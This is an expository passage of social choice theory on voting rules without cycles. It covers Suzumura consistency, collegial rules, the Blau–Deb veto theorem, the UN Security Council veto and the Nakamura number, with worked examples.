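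A weak form of completeness requires only that, at every profile, the group can compare at least one pair of different options. Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, shows that no normatively desirable rule satisfies even this condition. For transitive relations, this follows quickly from Weymark's theorem. If one oligarch's ranking is the exact reverse of another's, every pair is unranked, so the condition again permits only one oligarch.

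People outside the oligarchy can still affect the outcome when its members are indifferent. Eisermann classified all the possibilities for transitive relations, using a unanimity condition that also covers weak preferences, and gave an example with three voters. Voters 1 and 2 are the oligarchs. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone. But if voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 prevails only when voter 3 doesn't object. A list of decisive coalitions would not show that voter 3 can block voter 2 but not voter 1.

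### Gaps that make no difference

Leaving options unranked doesn't always prevent a dictator. Holliday and Kelley show that Arrow's conclusion follows from a single condition on strict preference, negative transitivity, which says that if x does not beat y and y does not beat z, then x does not beat z. Equivalently, if x beats z, any third option must lose to x or beat z.

Every complete and transitive ranking satisfies negative transitivity, but so do some relations that are neither complete nor transitive. Suppose x ties with y, y ties with z, and x and z are unranked against each other. This relation contains no strict preferences, so it cannot violate negative transitivity.

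To prove the theorem, we treat every unranked pair as a tie. The new relation ranks x at least as high as y whenever y does not beat x. It is complete, and negative transitivity makes it transitive. Its strict preferences are the same as before, so weak Pareto and independence still hold. By Arrow's theorem, the new rule has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the original rule.

An incomplete ranking can thus avoid a dictator only if its strict preferences violate negative transitivity at some profile. The town's strict preferences violate it because the cheap bridge beats the expensive bridge, but the expensive tunnel neither loses to the cheap bridge nor beats the expensive bridge.

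### Preferences by degree

Duddy and Piggins try to weaken the veto by letting social preference come in degrees between 0 and 1. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which society prefers x to y is roughly the share of people who do. In the nine-voter example, the degrees are 6/9 for a over b, 7/9 for b over c and 4/9 for a over c. One objector can keep a degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0.

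Whether such a rule counts as transitive depends on how we extend transitivity to degrees. If the degree for a over c had to be at least the smaller of the other two, the rule would fail, because that minimum is 6/9. A more lenient version requires only the sum of the two degrees minus 1, which is 4/9, the degree the rule gives. Proportions always pass this test, because at least that share of the voters must hold both preferences. Duddy and Piggins prove that full vetoes return unless the chosen version of transitivity allows two positive degrees to combine to zero, as the lenient one does.

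This makes a veto less drastic, but a town that has to build something still needs to decide what degree is high enough. Once it sets a cutoff, it is using a voting threshold again, which can produce cycles.

### Suzumura consistency

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition weaker than transitivity for incomplete relations. A relation is Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. In symbols, if x₁ R x₂, x₂ R x₃ and so on up to xₖ, then xₖ P x₁ must not hold. For complete relations, the condition is equivalent to transitivity.

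In the example with nine voters, b beats c and a ties with both when the threshold is seven votes. This relation is quasi-transitive but not Suzumura consistent. A trader with these preferences could swap b for a and a for c without minding, then pay a small fee to get b back, and end up poorer with the same option. With a threshold of six, a beats b and b beats c. If we leave a and c unranked instead of tied, the relation is Suzumura consistent but not quasi-transitive.

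Suzumura proved that a relation is Suzumura consistent exactly when we can extend it to a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all its weak and strict preferences. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley argues that rational preferences need only be Suzumura consistent.

Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, studied what the condition implies about which coalitions can be decisive. They found that without completeness, transitivity and quasi-transitivity allow the same families of decisive coalitions. Suzumura consistency and acyclicity are also equivalent in this respect, but the usual notion of a decisive coalition is no longer adequate for them.

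Their example has seven people and three options. Society finds x at least as good as y if nobody prefers y to x, or if exactly five people prefer x and exactly two prefer y. So x beats y by five votes to two, but if one of the two opponents becomes indifferent or switches to preferring x, the pair becomes unranked. The five supporters can defeat two opponents but are not decisive, because the result depends on the other two people's preferences.

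Bossert and Suzumura therefore describe power through pairs of coalitions in which one prevails against the other, and show that chains of such pairs cannot form a cycle. Which coalition prevails may also depend on the options. Under another of their rules, society prefers a particular option x to a particular option y whenever people disagree about the two, and leaves every other pair they disagree about unranked.

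Nobody has a veto in the seven-person example, since any two people can lose to the other five. The absence of vetoes doesn't depend on the example's strange treatment of extra supporters. Consider a rule under which x beats y if it gets at least five of the seven votes, and a pair stays unranked if neither option gets that many. This rule has neither a dictator nor an oligarchy. With three options, a cycle would need at least 15 votes, but each person can support at most two of its three steps, which gives at most 14. The rule can cycle once there are four options, so whether it works depends on how many options the group faces, as with acyclic rules generally.

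The table assumes unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and a finite group.

| Requirement on the social relation | Minimum number of options | Resulting power structure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | 3 | Dictator |
| Negatively transitive strict preference, gaps allowed | 3 | Dictator |
| Semiorder | 4 | Dictator |
| Interval order | 4 | Dictator |
| Complete and quasi-transitive | 3 | Oligarchy; disagreements between members become ties |
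| Transitive, gaps allowed | 3 | Oligarchy; disagreements between members become gaps |
| Quasi-transitive, gaps allowed | 3 | Oligarchy; disagreements become ties or gaps |
| Suzumura consistent, gaps allowed | 3 | No cycles among coalitions that prevail against each other; an oligarchy is not inevitable |

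## Requiring only that there be no cycles: who gets a veto

Suppose a committee has a chair and two other members. One option beats another if the chair and at least one other member strictly prefer it, and two options tie if neither beats the other. This rule never produces a cycle. The chair always prefers the winning option to the one it beats, so a cycle in the committee's preferences would also be a cycle in the chair's, and the chair's ranking has no cycles.

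The resulting relation is acyclic, but it isn't always quasi-transitive.

| Member | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Chair | x, y, z |
| Second member | z, x, y |
| Third member | y, z, x |

The chair and the second member make x beat y, and the chair and the third member make y beat z. Quasi-transitivity would require x to beat z, but the second and third members both prefer z to x, so x and z tie. Under majority rule, z would beat x, which would complete a cycle.

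Gibbard's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and in fact the rule has no oligarchy. Only the chair has a veto, because the chair and either of the other members can together outvote the third. So an oligarchy would have to consist of the chair alone, but the chair can't make x beat y without help.

The committee also has a strict preference on more pairs than it would under an oligarchy of two or three. If each member is equally likely to prefer either of two options, at least one other member agrees with the chair on three quarters of pairs, and the committee has a strict preference on all of these. Under an oligarchy of two, it would have one on only half.

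The chair still has a large advantage. Nothing can beat the chair's favourite, so it is always acceptable. If nobody is indifferent between any two options, another option is acceptable only if both other members prefer it to the chair's favourite.

### Collegial rules and Brown's theorem

The people who belong to every decisive coalition form the rule's collegium, and a rule is collegial if there is at least one such person. Here the decisive coalitions are the chair with the second member, the chair with the third, and all three together, so the collegium contains only the chair.

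An oligarchy is a decisive collegium. Members of a collegium that is not decisive need outside support, which gives outsiders bargaining power. The chair can choose between two possible allies but needs one of them.

In 1975 the economist Donald Brown proved that if there are enough options, an acyclic rule has to be collegial, meaning that somebody belongs to every decisive coalition. Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, showed that the threshold is the number of people. If there are at least as many options as people, every acyclic rule that satisfies unrestricted domain and weak Pareto is collegial.

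To prove this, suppose nobody belongs to every decisive coalition. Each of the n people is then left out of at least one, so some collection of at most n decisive coalitions has no member in common. Call these coalitions D₁ to Dₘ, and take m options, x₁ to xₘ. Let everyone in D₁ prefer x₁ to x₂, everyone in D₂ prefer x₂ to x₃, and so on, until everyone in Dₘ prefers xₘ to x₁. Nobody belongs to all m coalitions, so each person needs to hold at most m − 1 of these m preferences, and some ranking always fits them. But every coalition is decisive, so society holds all m preferences, which form a cycle.

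When there are fewer options than people, a rule can be acyclic without a collegium. If nine voters require eight votes for a win, any eight of them are decisive, so no voter belongs to every decisive coalition. The rule is still acyclic as long as there are at most eight options. At most one voter can fail to support each step of a cycle, so in a cycle of eight steps or fewer, at least one of the nine would have to support every step. No voter who ranks the options can do that.

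Under Gibbard's conditions, the members that two decisive coalitions share also form a decisive coalition. This need not hold for acyclic rules. In the committee, two decisive coalitions share only the chair, who isn't decisive alone. Brown's theorem guarantees only that all the decisive coalitions have someone in common, so they form a prefilter. *Social Decision Functions and Strongly Decisive Sets* credits Brown with extending the theory from Arrow's rankings to acyclic choice in this way. Packel (1980), in *Power Structure and Cardinality Restrictions for Paretian Social Choice Rules*, found a similar threshold for rules that pick a set of outcomes directly. When there are more outcomes than voters, all the coalitions that can prevent an outcome have a member in common.

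A rule with a collegium can still produce cycles. Ferejohn and Fishburn give an example with a dictator, whose strict preferences society always follows. When the dictator is indifferent between the two options being compared, society prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, but it produces a cycle if the dictator is indifferent among all three. The committee avoids this problem because an option can win only if the chair strictly prefers it.

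### The Blau–Deb theorem

Someone can belong to the collegium because the group needs their support on one pair of options, even if they have no influence over another. To derive a veto over every pair, Blau and Deb added two conditions to independence and acyclicity in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* (1977).

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike. If everyone compares x with y in one profile as they compare z with w in another, then society does so too.
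- Monotonicity: if x P y, and some people then change their minds in favor of x while nobody changes their mind in favor of y, then x still beats y.

A coalition has a veto if society never strictly prefers y to x when every member of the coalition strictly prefers x to y. The theorem shows that if the voters are divided into separate coalitions, with no more coalitions than options, at least one coalition has a veto. If there are at least as many options as voters, each voter can be a coalition of one, so some individual has a veto.

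Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, state the theorem in this form. (Their preprint has "at least" as many coalitions as options, which must be a slip, since the result about individuals would not follow from it.)

We divide the voters into coalitions G₁ to Gₘ and suppose that none has a veto. Then for each coalition there is some profile in which all its members prefer one option to another and society has the opposite preference. By neutrality, the same can happen with any two options. By monotonicity, society still has the opposite preference if everyone outside the coalition shares it. So no coalition can block a change that everyone outside it wants. We now give the coalitions the following rankings.

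| Coalition | Ranking, best first | Only step it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | x₂, x₃, …, xₘ, x₁ | x₁ over x₂ |
| G₂ | x₃, …, xₘ, x₁, x₂ | x₂ over x₃ |
| … | … | … |
| Gₘ | x₁, x₂, …, xₘ | xₘ over x₁ |

Each ranking is the one above it with the first option moved to the end. Everyone outside G₁ prefers x₁ to x₂, so x₁ P x₂. Everyone outside G₂ prefers x₂ to x₃, so x₂ P x₃, and so on until xₘ P x₁. This is a cycle, so at least one of the coalitions must have a veto.

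If there are more than m options, we can put the rest at the bottom of every ranking. They lose to x₁, so every option is beaten. Holliday and Pacuit accordingly note that the theorem needs only a weaker condition than acyclicity, namely that the full menu has an unbeaten option at every profile.

The theorem also applies to large electorates. Suppose a million people vote on five candidates under a rule that treats all voters alike. If we divide the voters into five coalitions of 200,000, one coalition has a veto, and by anonymity so does every other group of 200,000. So a candidate whom nearly 80 percent of voters prefer to a rival may be unable to beat that rival.

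Even this assumes that the rule only has to handle five candidates. An electoral law has to work for any number of candidates, and we might want its verdict on two candidates to be the same whoever else is running. Holliday and Pacuit show that some individual then has a veto however many voters there are, even with only three candidates. If a million voters faced a million candidates, the theorem implies that one voter would have a veto. If all but three candidates then withdrew, the verdicts on those three couldn't change, so that voter would keep the veto. Holliday and Pacuit avoid this conclusion by weakening independence.

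Suppose there are at least as many options as voters, and voter 1 has a veto. If voter 1 is indifferent among all the options, the remaining voters are in effect using a rule for a smaller group that meets the same conditions, so one of them has a veto. If that voter is indifferent too, a third voter has a veto, and so on. Blau and Deb describe this as a hierarchy that includes every individual.

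They also use it for infinitely many options, where society might keep moving to something better forever without completing a cycle. They prove that this can happen only if some individual has an endless series of improvements. Otherwise the first veto holder eventually becomes indifferent to all further moves, then the second, and so on until everyone is indifferent. By neutrality, society is then indifferent too.

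### Rules that treat options differently

Many real rules are not neutral. Suppose a dining club with nine members requires a unanimous vote to prefer one venue to another, except that eight votes are enough to decide between the Crown and the Anchor. This rule cannot produce a cycle unless at least eight members have cyclic preferences themselves. All nine members belong to the collegium, since no eight of them can get their way on every pair. But no single member can veto a choice between the Crown and the Anchor.

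Without neutrality, no one is guaranteed a veto over every pair, but we can still find a minimum number of pairs that someone can veto. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, assumed only acyclicity and Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They proved that if there are more options than people, some person can veto at least a certain number of pairs, which depends on how many options and people there are. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that this person can veto approaches one.

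To see why, suppose Ann and Bob share a house and are comparing four ways to decorate it. Plans a and b differ only in the colour of Ann's room, and plans c and d differ only in the colour of Bob's. Each person decides about their own room, so neither can veto the other's choice.

| Person | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ann | d, a, b, c |
| Bob | b, c, d, a |

Ann's choice makes a beat b, and Bob's makes c beat d. Both prefer b to c and d to a, so by weak Pareto b beats c and d beats a, which completes a cycle among the plans. This is Sen's liberal paradox of 1970. In *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, Banks (1995) derives it from the same family of results as the Blau–Deb theorem and Brown's theorem. All of these follow from a general condition for acyclicity that Ferejohn and Fishburn found.

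A similar construction works for n people and m options. For each person i, we look for options aᵢ and bᵢ such that aᵢ can beat bᵢ even though i prefers bᵢ. If we can find such a pair for everyone without using any option twice, we can arrange the pairs in a circle and let everyone prefer b₁ to a₂, b₂ to a₃, and so on around to a₁. Within each pair, we give people whatever preferences make aᵢ beat bᵢ. The social preference then forms a cycle, but each person's preferences fit into a ranking because person i disagrees with the step from aᵢ to bᵢ.

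So under an acyclic rule we cannot find all these pairs. If we choose them one person at a time, we must get stuck at someone, having used at most 2(n − 1) options. Every ordered pair that this person cannot veto must then include a used option. Each option belongs to 2(m − 1) ordered pairs (counting a over b and b over a separately, since someone may be able to block only one of them), so this person lacks a veto on at most 4(n − 1)(m − 1) of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, a share of at most 4(n − 1)/m. With three people and 100 options, somebody can veto at least 92 percent of the ordered pairs, and with 1,000 options at least 99.2 percent.

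When there are fewer options than people, there may be no individual with this kind of power. But David Kelsey showed in 1985 that small coalitions can then have similar vetoes. Limiting the vetoes of the smallest such coalitions does little to disperse power, because if they can veto only the minimum possible number of pairs, every larger coalition can veto every pair. The dining club is similar, since single members can veto every pair but one, and any two members together can veto them all.

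### Rules that respond to a change of mind

Thresholds and vetoes both make a rule less responsive to changes in votes. If nine voters need eight votes to rank one option above another, a 7 to 2 split is a tie, and it remains a tie even if five voters switch sides and make it 2 to 7. Majority rule never ties when the number of voters is odd and none are indifferent.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May made this into a condition called positive responsiveness. If x at least ties with y, and one person then changes their mind in favor of x, x must beat y. May proved that with two options, majority rule is the only positively responsive rule that treats all people alike and both options alike (Horan, Osborne and Sanver 2019, *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*).

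In 1972, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein studied rules for three or more options and at least three people that satisfy unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They proved that any such rule has a dictator if it is also quasi-transitive and positively responsive. This follows quickly from Gibbard's theorem. Without a dictator there would be at least two oligarchs, and when they disagreed, a third person's change of mind couldn't break the tie.

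The theorem fails for two people, because there is no third person to break the tie. Majority rule for two people is quasi-transitive and positively responsive, and neither person is a dictator.

Their second theorem weakens quasi-transitivity to acyclicity and requires at least four people. Under these conditions, someone has a veto. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, write that this person "might be considered a 'vetoer.'" The theorem doesn't assume neutrality, and it applies whenever there are three or more options, even if there are far more voters than options.

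The theorem requires at least four people, and a rule for three shows why. Suppose a club of three is choosing among two proposals and its current arrangement.

- The members decide between the two proposals by majority vote.
- A proposal beats the current arrangement if at least one member prefers it and at most one member opposes it.
- The current arrangement beats a proposal if at least one member prefers the arrangement and nobody prefers the proposal.

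Under this rule, any one change of mind breaks a tie, nobody has a veto between the two proposals, and there are no cycles. To see why there are no cycles, suppose the first proposal beats the current arrangement and the arrangement beats the second proposal. Then nobody prefers the second proposal to the arrangement, so at least one member prefers the first proposal to the second and at most one prefers the second to the first. The second proposal therefore can't beat the first. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction.

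*Limits of acyclic voting* (Duggan 2016) proves that some voter still has a veto even if a single voter can't always break a tie. This weaker assumption may be more reasonable, since few people in an electorate of millions would mind if breaking a tie took a few thousand voters. The proof assumes that every tie breaks when roughly a third of all voters reverse their preference in the same direction, along with at least three options, acyclicity, independence and weak Pareto.

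Voting thresholds help explain why the result involves a third. Suppose 99 voters face three options. To rule out cycles, they need a threshold of at least 67 votes, because at 66, three equal blocs with rotating rankings would produce a cycle. Under the 67-vote rule, nobody has a veto. But if the voters are split 66 to 33, the less popular option can win only if 34 people, just over a third, switch to it. So a rule can avoid both cycles and vetoes, but only if it is slightly less responsive than Duggan's condition requires.

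When there are many options, Duggan can relax the condition until it requires only that n − 2 reversals break a tie. Any weaker condition would add nothing to weak Pareto. If nobody is indifferent and x ties with y, weak Pareto ensures that at least one person already prefers x, so n − 1 reversals are always enough to make the preference for x unanimous.

### The Security Council and the price of a veto

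The best-known collegial body is the United Nations Security Council. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A substantive resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it.

If nobody abstains, a decisive coalition consists of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. The permanent members are the collegium, but they are not an oligarchy, because they can't pass anything without four elected members. Any seven elected members can also block a resolution together, since that leaves only three to join the permanent five.

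The Council doesn't treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. This could in principle allow cycles, as with Ferejohn and Fishburn's indifferent dictator, but only if all five permanent members were indifferent among all the options in the cycle. A permanent member that preferred one of those options to another would oppose at least one step. With all five indifferent, each step would need the support of at least nine of the ten elected members, which is possible only in a cycle of at least ten options.

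These vetoes make it much harder for the Council to act. If each member were equally likely to vote for or against a resolution, independently of the others, 30 percent of resolutions would pass under a nine-vote rule without vetoes, but only 2.6 percent would pass under the Council's rule. These figures are useful only for comparing the rules, because real members' views are correlated and diplomats seldom propose resolutions they expect to fail.

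The vetoes are also not neutral in practice. Like the Polish veto, they preserve the status quo, which favors any permanent member that likes it. In February 2022 Russia blocked a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 members voted for it. Two years later the United States blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that 13 members voted for.

The great powers insisted on the veto in 1945 because they didn't want an organization that could order sanctions or military action against their will. This is a serious argument, since outvoting a major power may lead to the kind of war the Council exists to prevent. But, like the case for unanimous juries, it has nothing to do with cycles, because the Council normally votes on one resolution at a time.

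How well vetoes work also depends on how members cast them. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, studied groups in which everyone has a veto but members have different information. They proposed majority rule with veto power, under which a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it, and a member can vote against it without vetoing it. They found that this rule is better for everyone than the usual forms of unanimity.

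It helps to separate a vote against from a veto. Suppose nine partners are considering a merger that would benefit all of them, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. If they all vote on their own evidence, a unanimity rule approves the merger only 4 percent of the time, while a majority vote approves it 90 percent of the time. Partners who realize this may vote in favor despite their doubts, but then the group loses the information in those doubts. With a separate veto, they can vote honestly and still stop a merger that would harm them.

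In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, the three economists recommended a simpler version, unanimity with constructive abstention, under which members can abstain without blocking a proposal. They reported that it also did well in laboratory experiments. The Council's permanent members have a similar choice, since their abstentions don't count as vetoes.

This research compares ways to use vetoes when everyone has one, so it supports a better design for bodies that need unanimous consent. It does not justify giving anyone a veto to avoid cycles. A body of fifteen that faces at most three options can avoid cycles without vetoes by requiring 11 votes, for the same reason that five votes out of seven were enough in the earlier example. In the same simple model, this rule adopts 5.9 percent of resolutions, more than twice as many as the Council's rule. With four options it can produce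 a cycle. The Nakamura number gives the corresponding limit on the number of options for any voting threshold.

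## Checking a voting threshold against the number of options: the Nakamura number

A body of 15 members that requires 11 votes cannot produce a cycle among three options, but it can among four. In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura showed how to find this limit for any rule defined by which coalitions can win. The limit depends on the smallest number of these coalitions that have no member in common.

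### Winning coalitions and the core

A simple game is a list of winning coalitions, game theorists' term for decisive coalitions. One option beats another if every member of some winning coalition strictly prefers it, and two options tie if neither beats the other. The list fully defines the rule, so the rule treats all options alike, and when the members of a winning coalition agree, nobody outside it can change the result. Under majority rule for nine voters, the winning coalitions are all the groups of five or more, so an option needs five votes to beat another even if some voters are indifferent.

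The core is the set of unbeaten options on the menu. Game theorists regard these options as stable because no winning coalition would agree to replace any of them with another option. In the nine-voter profile, majority preferences form a cycle, so the core of {a, b, c} is empty.

The Nakamura number of a simple game, written ν, is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. For majority rule with nine voters it is 3, because any two majorities overlap, but the three coalitions made up of voters 1 to 5, voters 5 to 9, and everyone except voter 5 have no member in common. If somebody has a veto, that person belongs to every winning coalition, so ν is infinite.

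### Nakamura's theorem

Nakamura proved that a finite menu of m options has an unbeaten option at every profile if and only if m is less than the Nakamura number ν.

For one direction, suppose m is less than ν but every option loses to some other. For each option, we pick a winning coalition whose members all prefer the option that beats it. This gives at most m coalitions, which is fewer than ν, so at least one person belongs to all of them. That person prefers something else to every option on the menu, including their own favourite, which is impossible.

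This argument uses only the fact that each person has at least one favourite. The same limit therefore applies to people whose preferences contain cycles, as long as each has some option on the menu to which they prefer no other, as Kumabe and Mihara (2011) proved in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*.

For the other direction, suppose m is at least ν. We take ν winning coalitions with no common member and use them to build a cycle through ν options, as in the proof of Brown's theorem. We have everyone rank any remaining options below these, so the core is empty.

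If a rule always leaves at least one option unbeaten when there are m options, it also does so for any smaller set of options. The social relation is therefore acyclic at every profile when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

### How to find the number

We can find the Nakamura number of a rule in three steps.

1. List the minimal winning coalitions, meaning those that would stop winning if any member left.
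2. Look for someone who belongs to all of them. Such a person has a veto, and the rule can handle any finite number of options.
3. If there is no such person, find the fewest minimal winning coalitions with no common member. The rule can always handle one option fewer than this number.

*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) explains that we need to check only minimal winning coalitions to find the Nakamura number. If some winning coalitions have no common member, we can remove people from each until it is a minimal winning coalition, and the smaller coalitions still won't have a common member.

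Counting the people missing from each coalition often helps, because coalitions have no common member exactly when everyone is missing from at least one of them. Suppose that no member of the Security Council abstains. Under the present rules, the five permanent members belong to every winning coalition, so we stop at the second step. But if any 12 of the 15 members could override a veto, a minimal winning coalition would have one of two forms.

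- All five permanent members and four elected ones, with six elected members missing.
- Twelve members, with three missing, at least one of them permanent.

Only coalitions of twelve leave out permanent members, and each leaves out three people, so we need at least two of them to leave out all five permanent members. A third coalition brings the total left out to at most 3 + 3 + 6 = 12, fewer than the Council's 15 members. Four coalitions can together leave out all 15, so ν is 4. With this override, the Council would always have an unbeaten option when choosing among at most three, the same limit as under an 11-vote rule without vetoes.

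When nobody has a veto, the size of the smallest winning coalition gives a quick check, because ν is at most one more than that size. Kumabe and Mihara (2007) restate this lemma of Nakamura's in *Computability of simple games*. It holds because each member of the smallest winning coalition is missing from some other winning coalition, so these coalitions and the smallest one together have no member in common. If an executive committee of three can act for an association of thousands, and none of the three has a veto, the association can't be sure of avoiding cycles among more than three options.

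### Voting thresholds

Under a quota rule, the minimal winning coalitions are the groups of exactly q people, and each leaves out n − q. Together, k of them leave out at most k(n − q) people. To leave out all n, we need k(n − q) to be at least n, and we can reach n with the smallest k that satisfies this. Therefore

ν = n/(n − q), rounded up.

If q = n, nobody is ever left out and ν is infinite. Otherwise, m is less than ν exactly when m(n − q) < n, which we can rearrange as

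q > n(m − 1)/m.

John Craven published this condition in 1971. Holliday and Kelley cite Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974) for the result that any lower threshold allows cycles. When there are at least as many options as people, only unanimity satisfies the condition.

The table applies the formula to nine voters. In the last column, as before, each voter is assumed to be equally likely to prefer either of two options.

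| Votes needed | Voters left out | Nakamura number | Options the rule can always handle | Chance of a strict preference on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 51% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4% |
| 9 | 0 | infinite | any number | 0.4% |

With nine voters, raising the threshold from five votes to six does not allow more options under this test, although about half of all pairs then tie. A threshold of seven votes is enough for three or four options.

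A threshold of six produces a cycle over three options when each of the three rankings in the running profile has three voters. Any two of these blocs form a winning coalition, and the three coalitions formed this way have no common member. The theorem guarantees only that a cycle occurs at some profile, and the six-vote rule produces none in the running profile itself, where the blocs have four, three and two voters.

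Because q must be strictly greater than n(m − 1)/m, a majority of exactly two thirds is not enough to rule out cycles among three options. Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. If everyone votes, this is 67 of 100 senators (ν = 4), which is slightly more than two thirds, and 290 of 435 representatives (ν = 3), which is exactly two thirds. If the chambers used these thresholds to choose among three options, three blocs of 145 representatives could produce a cycle, but the senators could not.

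### Majority rule with four voters

If a majority means more than half of all the voters, ν is 3 for every group of three or more people except a group of four. Four voters need three votes for a majority, so ν is 4/(4 − 3) = 4, and their majority preferences over three options never form a cycle.

The exception disappears if an option needs only more supporters than opponents to win. If one of the four voters is indifferent among all the options, the other three can produce a cycle in which each option beats another by 2 votes to 1.

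Four voters and three options are also an exception in a November 2026 paper on strategic voting, *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, by Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti. They study rules that always choose a single winner, so an empty core doesn't leave the group without a decision. They show that an empty core can still cause problems if the rule always elects any option that more than half of the voters rank first.

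Suppose again that three voters hold each of the rankings in the cycle. Whichever option wins, six voters prefer some other option, and they can elect it by all ranking it first. They don't need to know how the other three will vote, which is why Arribillaga and colleagues count the manipulation as obvious. They describe their construction as related to Nakamura's, and prove that such a manipulation is always possible with at least three voters and three options, except with four voters and three options, where the Borda count is immune.

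### Weighted votes

In many organizations some members have more votes than others. Let W be the total number of votes and q the number needed to win. A winning coalition can leave out members with at most W − q votes between them, so finding the Nakamura number ν is a packing problem. Each box has capacity W − q, each member takes up as much room as they have votes, and ν is the smallest number of boxes that will hold everybody. A member with more than W − q votes doesn't fit into a box and has a veto.

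Suppose five shareholders own 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of a company, and a decision needs 60 percent. The capacity is 40. The largest shareholder fills one box, the next two fill another, and the last two share a third, so ν is 3 and the company can be sure of handling only two options. If it raises the threshold to 61 percent, the capacity falls to 39 and the largest shareholder no longer fits in a box. The company can then handle any number of options, but only because that shareholder has a veto. The United States has a similar veto in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes and it holds about 16.5 percent.

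Freixas and Kurz give bounds that can be computed without solving the packing problem. The boxes must together hold all W votes, so ν is at least W/(W − q), rounded up. This is the formula for quota rules, with votes in place of people.

For the upper bound, suppose all weights are whole numbers and the largest, w, fits into a box. We fill each box until the next member doesn't fit, then start a new one. Every box except perhaps the last then contains at least W − q − w + 1 votes, so ν is at most W/(W − q − w + 1), rounded up.

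These bounds can be far apart. In one of Freixas and Kurz's examples, ten members have 9 votes each, four have 2 and two have 1, and a coalition needs 90 of the 100 votes. The lower bound is 10 and the upper bound is 50, but the Nakamura number is 11. Each member with 9 votes needs a separate box of capacity 10, which leaves too little room for a member with 2 votes, so the four members with 2 votes share an eleventh box.

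The gaps matter less when many small voters can fill them. Freixas and Kurz prove that the lower bound becomes exact if enough members with one vote each join and the threshold stays the same share of the total. In general, though, finding ν can be hard. Even deciding whether two boxes are enough is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for large bodies.

### Policies that vary by degree

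A city deciding how much to spend on schools and roads has infinitely many possible budgets. Nakamura's theorem can't guarantee an unbeaten option among infinitely many, but it allows people to have any preferences, and their preferences over budgets usually have more structure than that.

We can represent each policy as a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is 2 for schools and roads. Suppose that preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity means that if someone prefers each of two policies to x, they also prefer any mixture of the two to x. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that if the possible policies form a bounded convex region that includes its boundary, an unbeaten policy exists at every such profile if and only if

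q > nd/(d + 1).

This is the condition for a finite menu with d + 1 in place of m. With nine voters, the guarantee therefore covers up to one dimension at a threshold of five or six votes, up to three dimensions at seven, and up to seven dimensions at eight. Schofield (1984) extended the guarantee in *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* to any simple game without a veto holder, provided that d is at most ν − 2.

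The number d + 1 is easiest to explain when everyone wants the policy to be as close as possible to their own ideal point. For each winning coalition, we draw the smallest convex region that contains its members' ideal points. On a map, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The members can't all agree to replace a policy in their region, because any change moves the policy further from at least one member's ideal point. So a policy that lies in all the regions is unbeaten.

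Eduard Helly proved that a finite collection of convex regions in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of them do. If d + 1 is less than ν, any d + 1 winning coalitions have a common member, whose ideal point lies in all their regions. Some policy therefore lies in every winning coalition's region.

The limit matters even for simple decisions. Suppose nine households live in three clusters of three, at the corners of a triangle, and have to choose a site for a playground. Each household wants it as near as possible, and changing the proposed site takes six votes. No site can be on all three sides of the triangle at once. If a site is not on a given side, the six households at the ends of that side would all prefer the point on it nearest to the site, so every site loses to another. If a change takes seven votes, at least one household from each cluster has to agree, so no site inside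 the triangle can lose.

Schofield (2017) gives a general converse in *Existence of Permutation Cycles and Manipulation of Choice Functions*. Cycles can occur once a finite menu has at least as many options as the Nakamura number ν, or once the policy space has at least ν − 1 dimensions. Any choice function compatible with the social preference can then be manipulated.

### Ties between options when nobody is indifferent

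A simple game is strong if at least one side wins whenever the group splits in two. Majority rule is strong when the number of voters is odd. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, show that a strong game with finitely many voters and no veto holder has a Nakamura number of at most 3.

To see why, suppose that a game is strong and nobody has a veto. We take a minimal winning coalition and one of its members, Ann. Because the game is strong and the coalition loses without Ann, she and everyone outside it form a winning coalition. Ann is the only member these two winning coalitions share. Since she has no veto, some third winning coalition excludes her, so the three have no common member and ν is at most 3.

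A rule that always leaves at least one of three options unbeaten, without giving anyone a veto, must therefore leave some pairs tied even when nobody is indifferent between them. With nine voters and a threshold of seven, this happens whenever the voters split 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

As with Arrow's theorem, having infinitely many people seems to avoid the problem. Kumabe and Mihara suggest they might represent future generations, or the criteria in a complicated decision. Suppose a coalition wins if at most one person is missing. Then nobody has a veto, and any finite number of winning coalitions share a member, so no finite menu can produce a cycle.

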